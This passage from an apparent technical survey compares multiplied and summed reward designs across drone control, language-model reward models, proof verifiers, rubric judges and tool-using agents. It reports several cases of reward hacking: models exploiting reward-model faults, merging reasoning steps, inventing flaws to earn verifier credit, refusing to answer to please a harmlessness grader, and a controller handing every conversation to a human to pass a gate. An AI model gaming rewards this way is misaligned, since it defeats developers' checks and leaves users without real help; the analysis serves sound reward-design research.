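When one score is near zero, the product directs almost all the learning towards that score, as the designer would want. But if two are near zero, as is often the case for an untrained agent, the agent has very little to learn from, because raising either one alone barely changes the product. Taking the root keeps the derivatives for the low scores large, and taking the log makes the derivative $1/r_j$, which doesn't depend on the other scores. A designer who uses the log needs either a floor on the scores or scores that never reach 0.

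All-or-nothing scores make the problem worse. Many methods for training language models let the model attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a model meets each of five requirements in 30% of attempts, independently. It then meets all five in 0.24% of attempts. If the reward is the product of the five scores, all 16 attempts in a group score 0 about 96% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is their average, some attempts nearly always score higher than others.

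### Drones and simulated robots

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, trained neural networks to control the motors of a four-rotor racing drone. They believed they were the first to choose multiplied rewards deliberately. Neuroflight, the framework they started from, summed five reward terms with multipliers ranging from 1 to a billion. Its developers had trained dozens of controllers that flew well in simulation, but only one could control the real drone.

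Mysore and colleagues used three scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how closely the drone follows the turning rates the pilot asks for, the second how smoothly the motors run, and the third how close the motors stay to 34% power, which is what hovering takes. The reward is their geometric mean, with a small constant $\epsilon$ added to each score:

$$r = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \min(1,\; r_k + \epsilon)\right)^{1/K}$$

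The constant acts as a floor, so the agent can still learn from the other scores when one of them is 0. If the scores are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the derivative for each of the 0.5s is 0.09, compared with 0 without the constant and 0.33 under an average. The constant doesn't help the agent raise the score that is 0. The tracking score is 0 for any error above 300 degrees per second, so reducing the error from 500 to 400 doesn't increase it. Mysore and colleagues ended training flights early when the error grew too large, which kept the agent from spending much time in that region. The power score can't act as a veto because a motor signal between 0 and 1 is at most 0.66 away from 0.34, so the score never falls below 0.34.

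All the controllers trained this way could fly the real drone, and training took under 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours. In real flights the average tracking error was 4.20 degrees per second, compared with 5.19 for Neuroflight's one good controller and 5.01 for a conventional controller. The motors drew 5.9 amps on average, compared with 22.9 for Neuroflight's controller and 8.1 for the conventional one. Mysore and colleagues had also changed the information the network receives and the commands it practises on, so the flights don't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the rewards.

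They tested that separately on four simulated tasks with three standard learning algorithms (DDPG, PPO and SAC). For each combination, they trained some agents on a summed reward and others on a multiplied one, then scored every agent on both rewards. The table shows four of the twelve combinations.

| Task and algorithm | Summed score, trained on sum | Summed score, trained on product | Multiplied score, trained on sum | Multiplied score, trained on product |
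|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running), DDPG | 2,273 | 1,659 | 656 | 696 |
| Acrobot (balancing two linked arms), SAC | 513 | 736 | 31 | 180 |
| Pendulum (balancing one arm), PPO | 287 | 312 | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| Ant (walking on four legs), SAC | 1,299 | −138 | 743 | 197 |

Agents trained on the product had the higher multiplied score in nine of the twelve combinations, and the higher summed score in six. On Half Cheetah, two of the three algorithms reached higher summed scores when they trained on the sum. Their agents ran faster, which outweighed their using more power and pushing more joints to their limits. On Pendulum, some agents trained on the sum ignored the penalties for speed and effort.

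Acrobot provides the fairest comparison, because it is the only task on which the sum and the product used the same scores with no tuned weights. All three algorithms did better when trained on the product, even when Mysore and colleagues measured the results by the sum. Agents trained on the sum got stuck in poor solutions.

The results for the product also varied less between training runs in 19 of 24 comparisons. Two of those 19 come from the Ant task with SAC, where the agents failed consistently. Mysore and colleagues found that SAC failed on this task even when the only reward was a normalised score for progress, so they blame that score, not the multiplication. This is reasonable, but a weak factor does more damage in a product, since the agent can't make up for it with the other factors. The weaker signal also affected the CaRL driving planner, which did worse than a planner with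 summed rewards when both trained on small batches.

### Language models with several reward models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ as $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Only differences in reward affect this probability, so the zero point is arbitrary and raw rewards can't be meaningfully multiplied.

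Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, supply a zero by choosing a reference response for each prompt. A response counts as good on quality $i$, such as helpfulness, if people would prefer it to the reference. The probability of this is $p_i = \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, and the training reward is

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i = \ln \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

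If people judge each quality of a given response independently, this is the log of the probability that the response is good on every count.

The log matters because of how the training works. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of response $y$, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, the best the model can do is to give each response a probability proportional to

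$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{u(y)/\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the log and the exponential cancel, and training multiplies each response's original probability by $\prod_i p_i$. A response that is certain to be bad on one count ends up with probability zero. If the developer used the product $P$ itself as the reward, the multiplier would be $e^P$, which is 1 when $P = 0$ and only about 2.7 when $P = 1$. A zero reward is therefore a very weak veto in this kind of training unless $\gamma$ is small. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the multiplier is still 1 when $P = 0$ but about 22,000 when $P = 1$.

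Adding the raw rewards is equivalent to multiplying the odds, $p/(1 - p)$. Wang and colleagues compare a response that is good with probability 0.9 on both of two qualities with one that has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The products of the odds are $9 \times 9 = 81$ and $0.818 \times 99 = 81$, so the two responses have the same raw sum. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.446, so the transformed reward favours the balanced response by 1.8 to 1. Odds have no upper limit, and raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the odds by about ten, although a person would barely notice the difference.

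The derivative of the transformed reward with respect to $r_i$ is $1 - p_i$, so a quality at 0.99 gives a signal of 0.01 and one at 0.45 gives 0.55, whatever the other qualities are. If the reward were the plain product $P$, the derivative would be $P(1 - p_i)$, which is close to zero for every quality when any one of them is close to zero. The log version still gives weaker qualities a larger signal, but one very low quality doesn't suppress the signal from the others.

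In the experiments, the two qualities were helpfulness and harmlessness. A response succeeded if it beat the original model's median response on both. The transformed rewards did better than a weighted sum of raw rewards, even when the sum used the best of the nine weightings tried. Part of the gain does not depend on training, because it also appeared when the researchers sampled up to 191 responses from the original model and kept the one with the highest combined reward.

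When training moved the model far from its original behaviour, the raw sum fell much further behind, because the model began to exploit faults in the reward models. Models trained on raw helpfulness alone wrote more of their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness kept telling people to see a therapist, a doctor or a lawyer. The transformation reduced both tendencies by making very high rewards, which are the most likely to come from an exploit, worth little. It protects less against errors in a reward model's low scores, because it concentrates the pressure to improve there.

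The choice of reference was essential. Applying the log and $\sigma$ with the reference fixed at 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from the Inada conditions, which economists often impose on utility functions. Under these conditions, an extra unit of a good is worth an unlimited amount to someone who has none and almost nothing to someone who has plenty. In the version that worked best, the transformation of a reward $r$ with threshold $\tau$ is

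$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ \beta\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

with $\beta = 2$ and $\tau = 0$. They applied it only to harmlessness and added the helpfulness reward unchanged. One point of harmlessness is then worth two points of helpfulness below the threshold, and $1/(1 + r)$ points above it, which is 0.25 at $r = 3$. This magnifies low rewards but doesn't create a veto. A response with a harmlessness reward of −3 gets −6, and a helpfulness reward above 6 makes up for it. The straight line also drops the unlimited value near zero that the Inada conditions require.

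They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the transformed rewards and used a larger model to compare its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, the model trained on transformed rewards won about 33% of comparisons, lost about 11% and tied the rest, so it won 75% of those with a winner. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that had a winner. The plain sum gave both rewards equal weight, so the test doesn't show whether a sum with more weight on harmlessness would have done as well.

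A model can satisfy a harmlessness grader by refusing to answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that a harsher penalty below the threshold discouraged this. When they removed the steeper slope there but kept the log above the threshold, the model avoided answering much more often and its helpfulness fell sharply.

### Multiplied checks on reasoning

A solution to a mathematics problem is correct only if every step is, so it seems natural to multiply the scores of the steps. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) tested this by using a reward model to score each step and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the product, average, minimum or maximum of the scores.

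The product and the maximum raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while the average and the minimum didn't. The maximum did best, improving accuracy by a third, even though one good step doesn't make a solution correct. All four lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where a single score for the whole solution worked best. These results are a poor guide to current models because the model tested could solve very few problems. Its accuracy was between 0.5% and 2.6% when it was trained on only one of the two problem sets with the product as the reward.

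When step scores are multiplied, a model can raise its reward by merging steps, without reasoning any better, because the product shrinks as steps are added. Similarly, a car could raise its score under the old CARLA scoring by stopping early. Longer steps may also make errors harder for the grader to detect.

*Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares adding and multiplying more directly. It trains a model on problems whose answers aren't provided. The model solves each problem several times, then rewrites it and solves the new version several times. The training target is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its frequencies in the two sets. Suppose a wrong answer appears in 60% of the first set and 5% of the second, and the right answer appears in 30% of each. The wrong answer has the higher sum, 0.65 to 0.60, but the right answer has the higher harmonic mean, 0.30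 to 0.09.

The reward for the rewritten problem is

$$(1 - w_f F)(1 - w_d D) \times I$$

where $F$ is a penalty for breaking the required format, $D$ is a penalty meant to discourage trivial rewrites, and $I$ is a gate that equals 1 if the answer matches the target. The additive version is $I - w_f F - w_d D$, with the same weights. On one level of the MATH problems, both rewards led to similar final accuracy, and the product learned slightly faster early on.

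The similarity isn't surprising, because the weights were usually 0.1. With those weights, a matching answer with both penalties at their maximum gets 0.81 under the product and 0.80 under the sum. The rules differ mainly when the answer doesn't match. The product then gives 0 whatever else the model did, while the sum still gives a slightly better reward for a well-formed attempt. The comparison therefore tests whether a small bonus for wrong answers is harmful, and the bonus seems to do little harm.

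The gate also checks whether answers agree with the model's own earlier answers, not whether they are correct. If a rewrite changes the problem, the target answer may be wrong for the new version. Two strong outside models gave the same answer to the original and the rewrite for about 89% of a sample of rewritten problems.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in a multiplied reward and fixed it by adding another factor. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, they trained a verifier, a language model that lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was at first the product of two factors. The first was a format gate that equals 1 if the response contains certain set phrases and a score in the right place. The second was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the human experts' score.

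With this reward, a verifier can give a bad proof the right score, invent the flaws it lists, and still get full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the listed flaws are real and justify the score, and multiplied the reward by its verdict:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Averaging the three rewards would still give 2/3 to a correct score with invented flaws, while multiplying them gives 0. The second model's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

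They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. That model's reward combines both rules:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z)$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ is the product of the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and says so, with a sound explanation, gets 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect, it gets 0. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, and one that the model wrongly calls worthless gets 0.76. The sum lets the model earn something for honesty about a problem it can't solve, which a full product would not.

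A perfect proof in the wrong format gets 0. This does little harm, because a model quickly learns to write a set phrase, and after that the format gate is nearly always 1. A model can also easily pass the gate without doing good work, so the gate only ensures that a program can read the output. The other factors have to prevent gaming, and they appear to have done so, since human experts who examined the final proofs gave them 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition.

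### Veto items in rubrics

For tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), in its instructions for writing rubrics, defines an "essential" criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, but gives it a numerical weight like any other. Suppose someone asks about chest pain, and the rubric has one essential criterion, to advise emergency care, with a weight of 3. Three easier criteria, on possible causes, tone and layout, have a weight of 1 each. In a weighted sum, an answer that meets only the easier criteria still gets half the points.

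*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this fixed reward per criterion as the reason models meet easy criteria instead of the one that matters. Its remedy is to group the criteria into dimensions, reward a dimension only if all its criteria are met, and add up the rewards. If a dimension has weight $w$ and the model meets its two criteria with independent probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected reward is $w p_1 p_2$, and its derivative with respect to $p_2$ is $w p_1$. So if advising emergency care and describing the causes share a dimension, a model that rarely advises emergency care gains almost no reward by describing the causes better. It can still get the points for tone and layout if they form another dimension. This preserves some learning signal, but it also means that failing to advise emergency care doesn't veto the whole answer.

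*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools safely, similarly limits the effect of its vetoes. An agent that breaks a strict criterion gets a penalty score for that dimension only, and the reward is a weighted average of the dimension scores. If the penalty score is 0 and there are three equally weighted dimensions, an agent that breaks a safety rule but scores a perfect 1 on the other two still gets a reward of 0.67.

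In other designs, a veto sets the whole reward to 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies a weighted sum by two gates. One is 0 if the response gets stuck in a loop or mixes languages. The other is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. If the judge can give scores such as 0.9, the second gate oddly rejects a response with essential scores of 0.9 and 0.9 but passes one with 0.5 and 1.

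*CARE* (2026) uses gates specifically against gaming. It adds criteria that detect known tricks and multiplies the reward by 0 if a response breaks any of them. As precedents, it cites rubric-based methods by Huang and colleagues (2025) and He and colleagues (2026), which also used vetoes successfully. *CARE* describes the result as making such tricks categorically unprofitable, but that depends on how often the judge catches them. Suppose a trick raises a response's score from 0.6 to 0.9. If the judge catches it in a share $d$ of cases, the expected reward is $0.9(1 - d)$, which is still above 0.6 when the judge catches less than a third of cases.

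A judge that catches most tricks may still not be enough, because training, like Barrington's maximiser, tends to find the variants it misses. A veto strengthens this tendency because a detected trick loses the entire reward. The developer has to keep adding criteria as new variants appear, and each new criterion raises the risk of a false alarm.

### Agents that score zero after one critical error

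ToolSandbox is a test in which a language model uses software tools to complete tasks for a user over several turns. Its overall score is a milestone score, which measures progress on the task, multiplied by a gate that is 0 if the model triggers a critical error. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared this gate with a linear penalty.

A small controller steers an agent between four kinds of action: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change, and making an irreversible one. Its training data came from copying the simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, trying every permitted kind of action, and letting the agent finish the task each time. The controller learned to predict task success, interaction cost and the chance of a critical error. It picks the action with the highest predicted success minus the other two predictions. Predicting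 the three outcomes separately worked slightly better than predicting the combined value directly.

The training target was therefore a sum, while ToolSandbox's score is a product. To calculate how much this mismatch could matter, Liu and colleagues considered a hypothetical selector that always picks the action with the best additive value. Under ToolSandbox's score, this selector achieves 91.5% of the improvement that a perfect selector could make over always taking the best single kind of action, so the mismatch loses at most 8.5% of that improvement.

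The weights explain why the two rules agree so often. Success is at most 1 and a critical error subtracts 1, so under the sum, an agent that completes the task but makes a critical error gets 0 before interaction penalties, the same as an agent that fails safely. The product also gives 0 in both cases. If a critical error subtracted only 0.2, the sum would let a successful agent keep most of its reward after making one, and the gap between the rules would probably be larger.

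The rules do differ for an agent that is failing. If the milestone score is $M$ and the chance of a critical error is $q$, independently of $M$, the expected scores are

$$M(1 - q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad M - q$$

Raising $q$ by 0.1 lowers the score by $0.1M$ under the product and by 0.1 under the sum. Under the product, an agent that expects a milestone score of 0.1 therefore loses 0.01, and one that expects to fail completely loses nothing. A gate on a success score thus deters critical errors least when the agent is doing badly, which is when it may be most likely to try something drastic. Deterring errors in failed tasks too requires a penalty that can push the score below zero.

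The product also doesn't guarantee that a higher average score means fewer errors, because successes on other tasks can make up for a zero on one, as in NAVSIM. With Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, as the agent, the controller raised ToolSandbox's overall score by 0.034 on task families like those it had trained on. The milestone score rose by 0.056, which outweighed a rise of 0.022 in critical errors. On new families, the overall score rose by 0.022 and critical errors by 0.004. In both cases, the uncertainty across task families is large enough that the true gain in overall score could be zero. Liu and colleagues therefore describe this as an improvement in competence, not safety.

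Their attempt to repeat the experiment on a second test, τ²-bench, shows how easily a controller can learn to pass the gate instead of doing the task. This test gives 0 to any conversation that doesn't end naturally. To save computing time, Liu and colleagues had cut off their trial conversations after a fixed number of turns, so almost every action scored 0 however well it worked. The exception was handing the user over to a human, which ends the conversation at once. The controllers chose this action at all 6,771 decisions in the evaluation.

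Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the grading and drew no conclusion about the controllers. They rejected labelling the cut-off conversations as finished because that would be fabricating data. Instead, they suggest letting every conversation run to its end, or giving partial credit for the checks an unfinished one has already passed.
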